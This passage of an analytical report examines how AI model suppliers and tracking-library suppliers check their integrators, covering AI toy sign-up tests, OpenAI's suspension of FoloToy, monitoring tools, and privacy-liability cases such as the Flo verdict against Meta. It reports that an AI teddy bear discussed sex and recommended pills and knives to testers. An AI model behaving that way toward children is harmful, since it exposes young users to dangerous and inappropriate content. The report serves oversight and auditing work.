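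These results are weak evidence about model APIs. Character.AI has trained its own models, so it has been both supplier and integrator, and its users write the characters. Its failures show that companion apps can mislead people, but they don't show whether an independent developer follows an API supplier's rules. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) finds that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing.

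### What an auditor can still count

Two of the duties in the duty table, age limits and telling people they are talking to an AI, are nearly as easy to observe as consent. An auditor could adapt the 15-second test to them without knowing which model an app uses:

1. Draw a random sample of chat apps from an app store, including general ones such as homework helpers.
2. Open each app and record whether it asks for the user's age or mentions AI before the first message.
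3. Enter an age of ten, and note whether the app stops the user, changes its behaviour or carries on.
4. If it stops the user, go back and enter an adult's age, to see whether the check can be passed with a false answer.
5. Ask the chatbot whether it is human, at the start and again after a long conversation.

This would produce a funnel like the one for consent. It would show how many apps leave end users without these protections, which a regulator needs to know first. It would not show whether an app had broken a particular supplier's rules, because those rules differ between suppliers and the model behind the app would usually remain unknown.

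Daily Voice reports that campaigners found many toy listings on Amazon that advertised the toys for children as young as three but set the age range to 16 to 18. An auditor who checked only the age setting would record these as products for older teenagers.

Testers may also be able to survey the filter settings of some apps. Some apps send requests to a model service directly from the phone, as Google's guide for mobile apps allows, and a tester who can decrypt that traffic could read the model's name and the filter thresholds. The survey would cover only apps built this way, which may come from smaller or less experienced developers than other apps do.

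For everything else, the auditor needs the integrator's help. A buyer can make this help a condition of the contract, and a regulator with the necessary powers can demand it. The most useful record is a sample of complete requests as they left the integrator's server, with personal data removed, because it contains the model's name, the filter settings and the written instructions together. The auditor should compare the sample with the supplier's invoices, in case the integrator uses a second model, and then repeat the behavioural test on the same version of the product.

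A model supplier already has much of this information for every account that uses its API. Without buying any toys, it can count how many integrators have left an adjustable filter off, or search their instructions for words such as "toddler".

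## Checking whether the supplier verifies anything

A model supplier may be able to search its customers' instructions for "toddler" but never do so. The fifth check therefore covers what a supplier has actually done before giving an integrator access, while the app is running, and after learning of a breach. Most suppliers reserve a right to review or suspend customers, but that proves little. Rejected applications, warnings and closed accounts are better evidence, especially if the supplier can show how it found the problem. They are weaker evidence if the supplier acts only after a journalist contacts it.

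### How Google and Meta enforce their own terms

Google has tightened its consent rules since Kollnig and colleagues ran their tests in 2020. Since January 2024, it has required developers who show its personalised adverts to people in the European Economic Area or the UK to use a consent tool that Google has certified. The tool sends the user's answer to Google with each request for an advert. If the answer is missing, Google can withhold personalised adverts, which costs the developer money. Google can check for missing answers automatically in every app.

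The check shows that an answer arrived, but not that the app asked properly or waited for the answer before sending data. Morel and colleagues tested apps that used the same industry framework Google's certified tools have to support, and those apps often shared the advertising ID before anyone had touched the banner. The requirement also covers only advertising, so it doesn't apply to an app that uses Google's analytics but shows no adverts.

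Meta, Facebook's parent company, prohibits developers from sending it health information. In February 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that at least 11 popular apps were sending Facebook sensitive data, including heart rates and details of menstrual cycles. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and concluded in February 2021 that Facebook had done little to enforce its ban. By then Facebook had built a filter to block incoming health data using a list of about 70,000 terms, but the filter was not yet fully accurate.

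In June 2022 the Markup, a news site that investigates technology companies, found Meta's tracking code for websites on the appointment pages of 33 of 100 leading American hospitals. On one site, the code sent Facebook a doctor's name and the search term "pregnancy termination". The reporters could see the data leave the browser but not what Facebook's filter did with it, so outsiders can't tell how well the filter works. A list of medical terms would also miss a notice that someone has just opened a period tracker, which contains no medical term but reveals something about the user's health.

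Facebook could also check consent using data it already has. If its library sends data in the first second after an app is installed, nobody can have read and answered a consent request. Facebook could list the apps that do this in Europe and write to their developers. In 2019, Privacy International still found seven well-known apps contacting Facebook on launch, so if Facebook ran such a check, it didn't stop them. The fourth claim, that the supplier does not verify, therefore looks largely true of consent in Facebook's library in those years.

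### OpenAI's review before launch

OpenAI began with much stricter checks than any tracking company. When it opened its API in June 2020, developers had to apply for access, and it kept a waiting list until November 2021. Until October 2022, developers with access also had to submit each app for approval.

OpenAI publicised the end of pre-launch review on 1 March 2023, when it made the model behind ChatGPT available to developers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* lists it among changes from the previous six months. OpenAI wrote that improvements in its automated monitoring had made the change possible. It also said it had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps", according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*. As Candid.Technology described it, developers could now build first, and OpenAI would look for problem apps in the traffic.

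The high approval rate is weak evidence that the review was unnecessary, because it doesn't measure how many bad products the review discouraged. Developers who expected a rejection had little reason to apply, and others may have changed their plans to pass.

Still, a review of written plans would probably have approved FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear that chats with its owner. Its worst failures appeared only in longer conversations, so a reviewer would have had to talk to the bear at length to find them. OpenAI could not do that for every app, but it could for a short list of products aimed at children, if it knew which products those were.

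### Signing up as a toy company

For its March 2026 report *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested what suppliers ask of new customers. The testers applied for developer access as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. They gave an email address and a credit card, and ticked a box to accept the terms.

Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (the developer of Grok) asked testers "no substantive vetting questions". Only Anthropic asked how the testers intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The testers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

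The three were Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewrite of an NBC News article. PIRG also searched online for toys whose sellers claimed to use a leading company's models.

| Supplier | Asked about use or minors at sign-up | PIRG built a test bear | Toys claiming to use its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Yes | More than 20 |
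| Google | No | Yes | At least 5 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Some |
| xAI | No | No | Some |
| Meta | No | No | None reported |

The test bears show that a new customer can build a working product with few checks, but they don't prove that any supplier broke its own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic allow products for minors, subject to conditions. The prototypes had no users to harm, and a supplier might still have intervened once children began talking to them. The result is more awkward for Google, which forbids apps directed at under-18s yet opened an account for a customer with "Toy" in its name.

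Anthropic's question is useful only if Anthropic acts on the answer. It could send the child-safety guidelines at once to a developer who says yes, and monitor that developer more closely later. But NBC News found that the additional guidelines on minors never appeared to developers who signed up as "individuals" instead of "organizations", according to NBC News Clone. A one-person toy company that truthfully signed up as an individual could therefore miss them.

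Some of the sellers' claims about models are doubtful. Sellers of several toys misspelled the names of OpenAI's products, or claimed that the toys used both OpenAI's and Google's systems. The claims are still worth following up, because either the toy uses the supplier's model or the seller is using the supplier's name falsely. Two testers could check 20 toys in a couple of days, with an hour of conversation per toy, and the toys would cost perhaps a few thousand dollars.

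OpenAI replied to PIRG that it has strict policies to protect minors and acts against developers who violate them. "These rules apply to every developer using our API", its spokesperson said, adding that OpenAI runs classifiers to help ensure that nobody uses its services to harm minors. OpenAI is thus claiming to check developers while they use the API rather than before granting access. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who says they are making a product for children. Such a list would also show the company which accounts to monitor most closely.

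### How OpenAI dealt with FoloToy

The FoloToy case shows what OpenAI did after it learned of a breach:

1. On 13 November 2025, PIRG published its tests of Kumma, which was running OpenAI's GPT-4o when it discussed sex with the testers.
2. Within a week, OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy withdrew its whole range of AI toys and began an internal safety audit, as reported in CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025).
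3. Later that month, FoloToy put the toys back on sale after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". Its website let owners choose OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models, as Landymore found in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*.
4. In December, OpenAI told NBC News that it was still banning the company.
5. In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, while FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1.
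6. In November 2026, PIRG found that Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations.

The evidence did not fully support the headline in step 3. OpenAI had not confirmed that it had restored access, and it later said that it had not. FoloToy's claim may have been false, or the company may have opened another account under a different name. If it opened another account, the ban did not work, which is plausible when a new account requires only an email address and a credit card.

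OpenAI suspended Kumma's maker soon after PIRG published, a severe penalty for a toy company just before Christmas. But Kumma's conversations on GPT-4o had gone through OpenAI's service before PIRG tested the bear, and OpenAI suspended the company only after outsiders reported what the bear was saying. OpenAI's monitoring either missed the problem or had not led to a suspension.

A comparison with Alilo, the maker of the AI bunny, suggests that the suspension may have helped make FoloToy's toy safer. Both companies had bad publicity and promised a review, but only FoloToy is known to have lost access to a supplier, and only FoloToy's fix worked. Two companies are far too few to show that the suspension made the difference, and FoloToy may have taken the problem more seriously.

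OpenAI's statement that it had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain also shows how hard it can be to find a customer. A search for a company's domain can miss an account that belongs to an intermediary or that an employee opened with a personal email address. To trace the toy, OpenAI could buy one, say an unusual phrase to it and search recent API traffic for the same words. If the phrase appeared, OpenAI would know which account to ask about. If it didn't, the toy was probably using another company's model or an open-weight one, unless the toy had misheard the phrase or its maker had reworded it.

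### What changed later in 2026

After the sign-up test, the main changes that model suppliers published were OpenAI's safety prompts for teenagers and the revised policies of November. These give developers clearer instructions, but none of the changes requires a toy maker to show a supplier its product before children use it.

*Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that the retailer had removed a number of children's chatbot toys from its website by early December. Amazon now requires brands that sell AI toys to get approval in advance and meet additional safety and privacy requirements. On 23 November, more than 150 organisations and experts had asked Amazon and eBay to act. The children's advocacy group Fairplay said that eBay had not taken the same step, and that a few toys were still getting through on Amazon. Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI toys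 for children that don't meet its certification requirements.

Amazon can see things a model supplier can't, such as a toy's box, advertised age range and reviews, but it doesn't see the conversations or know which filters are running. It removed Alilo's and GoLabs' toys, which had failed PIRG's tests, but also Miko's. Miko says the same report credited it with the most consistent safeguards. Amazon hasn't explained how it will judge applications, so it's too early to say whether its approval process will distinguish safe toys from unsafe ones or mainly keep the whole category off the site for a while.

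Two states have gone further than any supplier or retailer by banning certain chatbot toys. California's four-year moratorium on certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16 starts on 1 January 2027, and New York's five-year ban on certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under starts on 22 February. Cross, quoted in Daily Voice, complained that AI companies leave safety to "unvetted third parties". The bans remove the need to vet toy makers in those states, but the same models will still be available for homework helpers and companion apps.

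### Tools for watching use

Model suppliers have four main tools for finding out who is using their models and for what.

| Tool | What the supplier can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic classifier | Which accounts send or receive harmful text | Misses harm that depends on who is typing |
| End-user identifier | Whether one user or many cause the problem | Depends on the integrator sending it |
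| Identity check | Who is behind an account | A banned company can buy access through someone else |
| Graded access | Whether a customer qualifies for a riskier model or setting | Leaves everything outside the restricted tier unchecked |

An end-user identifier is a code, usually a scrambled username, that the integrator attaches to each request. It lets the supplier recognise a repeat offender without learning their name. OpenAI and Anthropic both provide a field for one. If one user of a homework app keeps asking for weapons instructions, the supplier can block that user without cutting off the others. The code doesn't reveal the user's age, but suppliers could add a field for an age band, so that a classifier could apply different rules to a reply about sex when the user is nine.

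Identity checks make bans harder to evade. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued ID from organisations that wanted certain advanced models, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. To regain access to those models, a suspended toy maker would need another person's ID as well as a new email address. But the check applied only to those models, whether or not the customer's product was for children.

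Suppliers can grade access to settings as well as models. In 2025 Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service ran its content filters by default, and customers had to apply for permission to switch them off. Google lets developers leave its adjustable filters off without asking permission. Microsoft therefore has a list of the customers with the weakest filters and their stated reasons, which is the kind of record an auditor would want.

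### False alarms, resellers and privacy

Classifiers produce many false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those but flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A supplier that closed an account at the first alarm would mostly punish innocent developers, and checking every alarm by hand would be expensive.

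Counting alarms by account works much better. With the same classifier, an app with 1,000 harmless conversations gets about 10 alarms, while an app with 1,000 conversations of which 5% go wrong gets about 57. The supplier can easily find the second app. But if only two conversations in 1,000 go wrong, the app gets about 12 alarms, which is hard to tell from chance. Kumma may have had similarly few bad conversations, since few children will talk to a teddy bear the way PIRG's testers did.

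The calculation wrongly assumes that all harmless apps set off alarms at the same rate. A sexual health clinic's app might set off more than a carelessly built toy app. The supplier can interpret the numbers only if it knows what each app is for, which is the best argument for asking developers at sign-up. Some may lie, but many will answer honestly, and a false answer would give the supplier a simple reason to close the account.

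Resellers weaken all four tools. If a toy maker buys access through a reseller, the supplier sees the reseller's account, which mixes traffic from many products. Because services that resell direct access need OpenAI's prior approval, OpenAI could require them to label each customer's traffic and apply its bans to their customers. An auditor should ask whether it does so, because otherwise a suspended company can return as a reseller's customer.

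Closer monitoring also means that more people and programs read what children say. Cross told Giella that a toy may send conversations to its manufacturer, the AI company and possibly other companies. In 2023, OpenAI began limiting how long it keeps API data to 30 days by default. This protects end users' privacy, but a parent who complains after two months may find that the conversation has been deleted. A supplier can reduce this conflict between privacy and investigating complaints by deleting ordinary conversations quickly and keeping only flagged ones for longer, although it would also keep many harmless conversations that were flagged by mistake.

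None of this works for an open-weight model that an integrator runs on its own machines. A hosting company could use all four tools, but a banned integrator can move to another host or buy its own computers. Strict checks on APIs may therefore push some careless developers towards open-weight models, which nobody monitors. That is a reason to keep the checks quick for honest developers, but not a good reason to have no checks.

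### Whether suppliers use the power they have

Companies that sell model APIs can verify far more than tracking companies can, and they do some of the checking they could do. The fourth claim is not wholly true of OpenAI's rules on harmful content for minors, because OpenAI uses classifiers and suspended FoloToy. If a tracking company learned of a missing consent screen only from the press and then cut the developer off within a week, it would be doing more than Facebook did in 2018.

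Suppliers mostly don't use this power for duties that depend on who the end user is. The clearest case is Google's ban on apps for under-18s. Google asked PIRG's testers nothing about children, and sellers openly advertised at least five toys as running on Gemini. On the public evidence, the fourth claim is true of this ban. It is less clearly true of Anthropic, which does ask about minors. But the question did not stop the testers from building their bear, and some developers never saw the guidelines that should follow it.

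Google checks for a consent signal before it shows personalised adverts in Europe, so technical difficulty can't fully explain the gap. The likelier reason is that European law has made missing consent expensive for Google, while a toy that breaks Gemini's terms has so far cost it little. OpenAI dropped its existing review when the number of developers was about to grow quickly, which suggests the same conclusion.

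Suppliers could resolve much of the remaining doubt by publishing, for each rule, how many accounts they reviewed, how many they warned or closed, and how many of those cases began with their own monitoring. An auditor or a large buyer should ask for the last number in particular. If nearly every case began with a complaint or a news report, the supplier is relying on other people to find breaches.

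## Finding who is liable for what a tracking library collects

The sixth check is to find out who is liable for the data when the contract requires the app to obtain consent and the app never asks for it. The contract may let the supplier recover its losses from the developer, but it doesn't bind regulators or the end user, who never signed it. Whether the supplier is also liable depends on which law applies, and usually on how the supplier used the data, what it knew and what it promised users.

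### Joint controllers in Europe

In Europe, an auditor should first find out whether the supplier uses the data for its own purposes. An analytics company that only produces statistics for the app developer, on the developer's instructions, is a "processor", and the developer alone is the controller. If the company also uses the data to target adverts or improve its other products, it is a controller too, even if the contract calls it a processor.

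The EU's Court of Justice decided the leading case on shared responsibility, *Fashion ID*, in July 2019. Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. When anyone opened a page, their browser sent Facebook their IP address and technical details about the browser, even if they had no Facebook account and never clicked the button. A consumer association sued the shop, which could not see the data or control what Facebook did with them.

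The Court held that the shop could be a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and transmitting the data. The shop had made the transmission possible by embedding the button, which it did to publicise its products on Facebook. But the shop was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it had no say in why or how Facebook did it.

The Court also decided that the shop, rather than Facebook, had to ask for consent, because the page sent the data as soon as it opened and a later request from Facebook would have come too late. The shop's request had to cover only the collection and transmission of the data.

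The ruling partly supports the tracking companies. Their contracts assign the task of asking for consent to the same party the Court chose, and for the same practical reason. But the ruling doesn't release the companies from responsibility, because a joint controller is still a controller and needs its own lawful ground for collecting the data.

Suppose a bookshop's app contains an advertising library that sends the advertising ID when the app opens, and the advertising company later adds the ID to a profile. Both companies are responsible for sending the ID. Under the GDPR, a user harmed by this can claim the full damages from either company, which can then recover the other's share. Only the advertising company is responsible for the profile. The bookshop is still liable for its part even if it never saw the data, and the advertising company can't use its contract to avoid liability to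 the user.

*Fashion ID* concerned a website and the data protection law that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR barely changed the definition of a controller. In March 2024, the Court applied similar reasoning to IAB Europe, the trade body behind the industry consent framework that Morel and colleagues tested. It held that IAB Europe could be a joint controller for users' recorded consent choices even without direct access to them. As in *Fashion ID*, that responsibility did not automatically extend to what other companies did later.

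### Proving consent that someone else collected

The GDPR requires a controller that relies on consent to be able to show that the user gave it. This is difficult for a supplier that has no direct contact with the end user. The CNIL, the French data protection regulator, considered the problem in a formal notice to the advertising company Vectaury in autumn 2018.

Vectaury collected people's locations and advertising IDs through a library inside its partners' apps and through the automated auctions in which apps sell advertising space. In these auctions, an app sends details of the user to possible bidders, and Vectaury kept those details for its own profiles. It had received auction data from more than 32,000 apps, most of which it had no direct dealings with.

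The CNIL found that users of the partners' apps had not given valid consent, partly because the apps did not explain clearly what would happen to the data. For the auction data, Vectaury relied on contracts in which other companies guaranteed that they had obtained consent. The CNIL held that such a clause was not enough and that Vectaury had to be able to show valid consent for all the data it held.

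The notice ordered Vectaury to comply within three months. It carried no fine, and the CNIL closed the case in early 2019 after Vectaury changed its practices. One notice from one country's regulator is a modest precedent, but in June 2023 the CNIL fined Criteo, a much larger French advertising company, €40 million, partly on the same ground. Criteo relied on the websites that used its tracking technology to ask for consent. The CNIL accepted this but held that Criteo still had to check that users had consented. Criteo's contracts had not required the websites to supply proof of consent, and it had not audited them before the investigation.

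For a supplier in France, then, failing to verify consent can itself be a breach. The fourth claim in the pattern, that nobody checks, therefore matters legally as well as suggesting carelessness. This is a problem for four of the ten libraries that Koch and colleagues tested, which could not record a refusal at all. A supplier that gives developers no way to pass on a refusal will struggle to prove that its other users consented.

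### The FTC's case against Flo Health

The United States has no general law requiring consent before an app tracks people. Liability has come from narrower rules, such as those against deceiving consumers, recording private conversations and collecting children's data. Which company is held responsible can depend on which rule is applied. A regulator and a jury dealt with the same data from the period-tracking app Flo and held different companies responsible.

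Flo asked women about their periods and pregnancies and promised to keep the answers private. It then sent information about them to Facebook, Google and other analytics companies through the tracking libraries in its app. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Flo alone. Flo had stopped sharing the data in early 2019, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Scrap Privacy Verdict Against Meta Over Health Data*. Its 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to tell users what it had done and get their permission before sharing health information again.

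The FTC accused Flo of deception because Flo had made the false promise. This approach holds the developer responsible for what it told its users but does not penalize the companies that received the data, and in this case Flo paid no fine either.

### How an answer about pregnancy reached Meta

Users sued in the same year, and their class action, *Frasco v. Flo Health*, named the suppliers as well as Flo. Google and the analytics company Flurry settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it. On 1 August 2025, the jury found that Meta, the only remaining defendant, had broken section 632 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a law against secretly recording confidential communications.

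The jury heard how the recording worked from Serge Egelman, a computer scientist who had tested old versions of the app for the users' side. Judge James Donato describes his evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025):

1. A new user had to complete a short survey, which began with "How can we help you?" She might choose "I want to get pregnant" and tap "Next".
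2. Flo's own code turned this into an event called "R_CHOOSE_GOAL" with the value "GOAL:GET_PREGNANT".
3. Flo's code then called a function that Meta had written, which recorded the event and its value.
4. Meta's code automatically added device and advertising identifiers, which Meta could use to match the answer to a Facebook profile.
5. The library sent everything to Meta's servers, whether or not the user had a Facebook account.

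The library didn't collect everything a user typed. When the survey asked a user for the date of her last period, for example, the library recorded only whether she knew it. But it also recorded what the app worked out from her answers, such as whether she was past her fertile days.

Flo's developers chose what to log and named the events themselves, whereas Facebook's library sends the automatic messages described earlier unless a developer changes the default. Meta still lost, even though one would expect Flo's choices to shift responsibility from Meta to Flo. A supplier can therefore be liable without having shipped a bad default.

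### What the users had to prove

Section 632 dates from the era of tape recorders. To win, the users had to prove that Meta had intentionally used an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of everyone involved. Meta disputed each of these elements and asked Donato to overturn the verdict, but he refused in September 2025.

Meta argued that the library was code and therefore not a device. Donato replied that the legislature had not meant to tie the law to any particular technology, and that even if the law required a physical object, the user's phone would qualify. Meta also argued that it had received only a second-hand report from Flo about what users had said. Donato held that the jury could reasonably find that Meta's code had captured the exchange directly, as it happened.

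Meta argued that Facebook users had consented because its own privacy policy said app developers could send it information about "how you use their services". Donato found that a reasonable user could think this too vague to cover answers about her periods. Flo's policy didn't help Meta either, because Flo had assured users that it would not share information about their cycles or pregnancies.

### Whether the terms protected Meta

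The dispute over intention matters most for other suppliers. Meta argued that Flo, which had put the library into the app and decided what to send, was the one using it. Meta also argued that it could not have intended to record health information, because its terms forbade developers from sending any.

The jury's test for intent was whether Meta wanted to record confidential conversations or knew "to a substantial certainty" that it would. California's courts designed this test to protect people who record a conversation by accident. One of their examples is a birdwatcher whose tape of birdsong happens to pick up two poachers talking.

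Donato held that the jury could reasonably find that Meta was no birdwatcher. In the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he pointed to evidence that:

- Meta made much of its money from advertising and used data from the library in its advertising systems
- a Meta privacy manager knew by 2016 that the library might send health information
- two of the groups of people to whom Flo aimed its adverts on Facebook were based on events from its app
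- Meta received the name of every app that sent it data, and could have cut off the health apps
- Meta did not restrict health information until several months after February 2019, the end of the period the case covered, and acted only after bad publicity

The terms counted for little against this evidence. Donato wrote that the jury was free to conclude that "actions speak louder than words". His reasoning resembles the CNIL's in Vectaury's case, although the laws are very different. In both cases, the supplier had a document that put the duty on someone else, but it lost because of what it did with the data.

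The evidence of intention also seems to be the verdict's weakest point. Meta pointed out that knowing of a risk of receiving health data is different from knowing that the data will almost certainly arrive. A manager's awareness in 2016 that something might happen proves only knowledge of a risk. The advertising groups are stronger evidence because they suggest that Meta's systems were using Flo's events, but an automated system can do that without any employee understanding what the events mean. A judge asked to overturn a verdict has to draw every reasonable inference in its favour, so Donato's refusal doesn't mean he would have reached the same conclusion himself.

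Other courts don't have to follow the jury's verdict either, because trials don't set legal precedents, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* points out. The law the jury applied is also only one state's. Even so, similar claims are advancing. A federal judge in California has since allowed four groups of Facebook users to sue Meta together over tracking tools on healthcare providers' websites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*.

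### What each company had to pay

The settlements total $59.5 million. The amounts in the table are from Courthouse News' *Menstrual app privacy suit nears $56 million payday* (2025).

| Company | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flo Health | Integrator | Settled for $8 million |
| Google | Supplier | Settled for $48 million |
| Flurry | Supplier | Settled for $3.5 million |
| AppsFlyer | Supplier | Users dropped their claims in 2022 |
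| Meta | Supplier | Found liable by the jury |

Google paid six times as much as Flo, the company that had made and broken the promise. A supplier can therefore end up paying most of the money owed for an integrator's conduct. The difference doesn't prove that Google was more to blame, since the two faced different claims and Google can afford far more. Donato said at a hearing on 29 October 2026 that he would give the settlements final approval, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

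The settlements cover 12 to 13 million people across the country, so they amount to less than $5 per person. The expected payments are larger, at $25 to $96 on average, only because the administrator expected about 6% of those people to claim, a rate Donato called a "failure".

Meta could owe far more. The California law sets damages at $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss, whichever is greater, and users don't have to show any loss. Donato also rejected Meta's argument that he should weigh how serious each violation was. The users' lawyers asked for $5,000 per person and estimated that the California group had 1.4 to 1.6 million members, for a total of $7 billion to $8 billion.

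By August 2026 Meta's potential bill had come down somewhat, to $6 billion, according to Dinzeo and Swift (2026) in *Meta's litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion*. At $5,000 per person, that would correspond to 1.2 million people.

Meta may pay much less than even this, because the users' lawyers told the court they would propose paying damages only to people who file a claim. If 6% of 1.2 million people filed for $5,000 each, the total would be $360 million. More people would probably file for $5,000 than for $50, so the claims rate could matter as much to Meta as any remaining legal argument.

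Meta was already preparing an appeal in September 2025, according to *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* (Grande, 2025). Until an appeal court rules on what counts as intention, regulators and buyers should treat the case as a serious warning to suppliers, not as settled law.

### Google's promise in *Rodriguez v. Google*

A month later, a second California jury found against a supplier, in *Rodriguez v. Google* (which has no connection with the study of Facebook's settings by Rodriguez and colleagues). This case also concerned tracking libraries in other companies' apps, but the users had a different complaint.

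Google's Web & App Activity setting lets account holders control whether Google saves what they do. The users in this case had switched it off, but Google kept receiving data about them from apps that contained its libraries, such as Firebase, its toolkit for app developers. Google said the data were not linked to anyone's identity and that its disclosures had explained what the setting did.

In September 2025 the jury found Google liable for two kinds of invasion of privacy and awarded $425.7 million. It rejected a third claim, under California's law against unauthorised access to computers. The award comes to a little over $4 for each of the about 98 million people the case covered, while each Flo user could receive $5,000. The amounts differ because the Google jury had to put a value on the harm, whereas section 632 sets a fixed sum.

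The users then asked the judge to make Google hand over $2.36 billion in profits as well. He refused in January 2026 and entered final judgment in March. A later challenge also failed.

Google lost because it had told its own users that they could switch the collection off, and the jury decided that it had invaded their privacy by collecting the data anyway. The verdict therefore gives only limited support to holding suppliers responsible when app developers fail to obtain consent. A tracking company that has no accounts, offers no such switch and makes no promises to end users could not lose in the same way. In *Frasco*, however, the users did not need a promise from Meta, because the law required everyone's consent to the recording.

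Taken alone, the Google verdict could discourage suppliers from offering privacy settings, since a company that offers no setting can't be held liable for one that doesn't work. An auditor should therefore record what a supplier's settings do as well as whether they exist. The auditor can test a setting by turning it off, opening a few apps that contain the supplier's library, and checking whether the library stops sending data.

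### When a supplier knows that the users are children

American law on children's data deals with suppliers more explicitly. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and the FTC's rule under it require a parent's verifiable consent before an online service directed to children collects personal information from anyone under 13. Since 2013, the rule has distinguished between an app and the outside companies whose code the app contains.

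The developer of a child-directed app is responsible for what the libraries inside it collect, even if the developer never sees the data. The company that supplies a library is responsible only if it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from users of a child-directed service. The FTC says a company will probably have this knowledge if the developer tells it directly that the app is for children, or if one of the company's employees recognises that the app is for children.

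Two FTC cases show how this happens. InMobi, an advertising network, let developers tick a box to say that their app was for children, and thousands did. InMobi tracked the users of those apps anyway, and in 2016 it agreed to pay $950,000 to settle charges that also covered its tracking of adults' locations. OpenX, which runs an advertising exchange, employed reviewers who looked at hundreds of apps with descriptions such as "for toddlers" and did not mark them as child-directed. OpenX agreed to pay $2 million in 2021.

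A court drew the same distinction between suppliers in a case about Tiny Lab, which made simple mobile games for children. New Mexico sued Tiny Lab and several of the advertising companies whose libraries were in its games. In 2020 a federal judge dismissed the children's privacy claims against most of the advertising companies because the state had not shown grounds for thinking they knew the games were for children. She let the claim against Google continue. According to the state, Google had reviewed the games for the family section of its app store, which gave it a way to know their audience that the other companies didn't have.

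The rule is fair to a supplier that has been deceived, since a company with libraries in thousands of apps can't examine every one. But it also rewards suppliers for staying ignorant. InMobi and OpenX got into trouble partly because they had asked developers about their apps or paid people to review them. A network that did neither would have been harder to charge, even if its library collected the same data from the same children.

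The weakness also affects the child-directed settings in the duty table. When a developer switches one on, the supplier learns that children use the app and becomes responsible for what it collects from them. If the developer forgets, the supplier may not find out and may keep collecting. A regulator can solve this by sending the supplier a list of child-directed apps that contain its library, so that the supplier knows about them.

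### Evidence to collect before assigning liability

An auditor can gather much of what these cases turned on from outside. The most useful items are:

- **A dated traffic recording**, with the library's version, showing what the supplier's code sent and whether it did so before the user had answered a consent request. Under *Fashion ID*, this identifies the step for which both companies are responsible.
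- **The supplier's terms on how it uses the data.** If it uses them for its own purposes, it is a controller in Europe.
- **Proof of consent for a sample of real users.** The auditor should ask the supplier for this, as the CNIL did, and not accept a copy of the developer's contract instead.
- **Promises to end users**, by either company, in privacy policies and settings screens.
- **Anything that shows what the supplier knew and when**, including complaints, reviews of apps and child-directed settings.

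The last item is usually the hardest to obtain, but some of it may be public. For example, after a Facebook employee answered the developer's complaint of May 2018, Facebook could hardly deny knowing that its library made contact too early. A month later, Facebook released an option to delay the data, which also helps to show what it could change.

Internal documents are stronger evidence, but outsiders rarely see them. In the Flo case, the jury saw a March 2019 email in which Meta's privacy manager told a senior colleague that questions about the library's data collection weren't new and the company had been "getting them for years". A buyer can't demand a supplier's emails, but it can send questions about consent in writing and keep the replies. The buyer will then have a dated record that the supplier knew, in case the supplier later denies it.

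## Finding who is liable when an app built on a model causes harm

The seventh check is to find out who has to pay, or answer to a regulator, when an app built on a foundation model hurts someone. A tracking company can break the law just by collecting data, as a jury found Meta had in the Flo case. To hold a model supplier liable, the injured person usually has to show that the model was defective or the supplier careless, and that this caused the injury despite everything the integrator did in between. The injury must also be of a kind the law recognises.

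### How the AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act sets out what companies must do before anyone is hurt. It doesn't entitle injured people to compensation, although a breach of the Act may help them prove a claim under another law.

The Act assigns duties by role. When a toy maker builds a talking bear on another company's model and sells it under its own name, the toy maker is the provider of the bear's AI system, and the other company is the provider of the model. A nursery that buys the bear and uses it with its pupils is a deployer. Most app developers are therefore providers, even if they think they are only using someone else's AI.

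The supplier's main duty to integrators, set out in Article 53, is to give them documentation that explains the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for them to meet their own legal duties. A supplier that knows its safeguards weaken in long conversations should presumably say so there, but it doesn't have to find out whether anyone reads the documentation. Suppliers of free, open-source models don't have to provide this documentation unless the model is in the most capable class.

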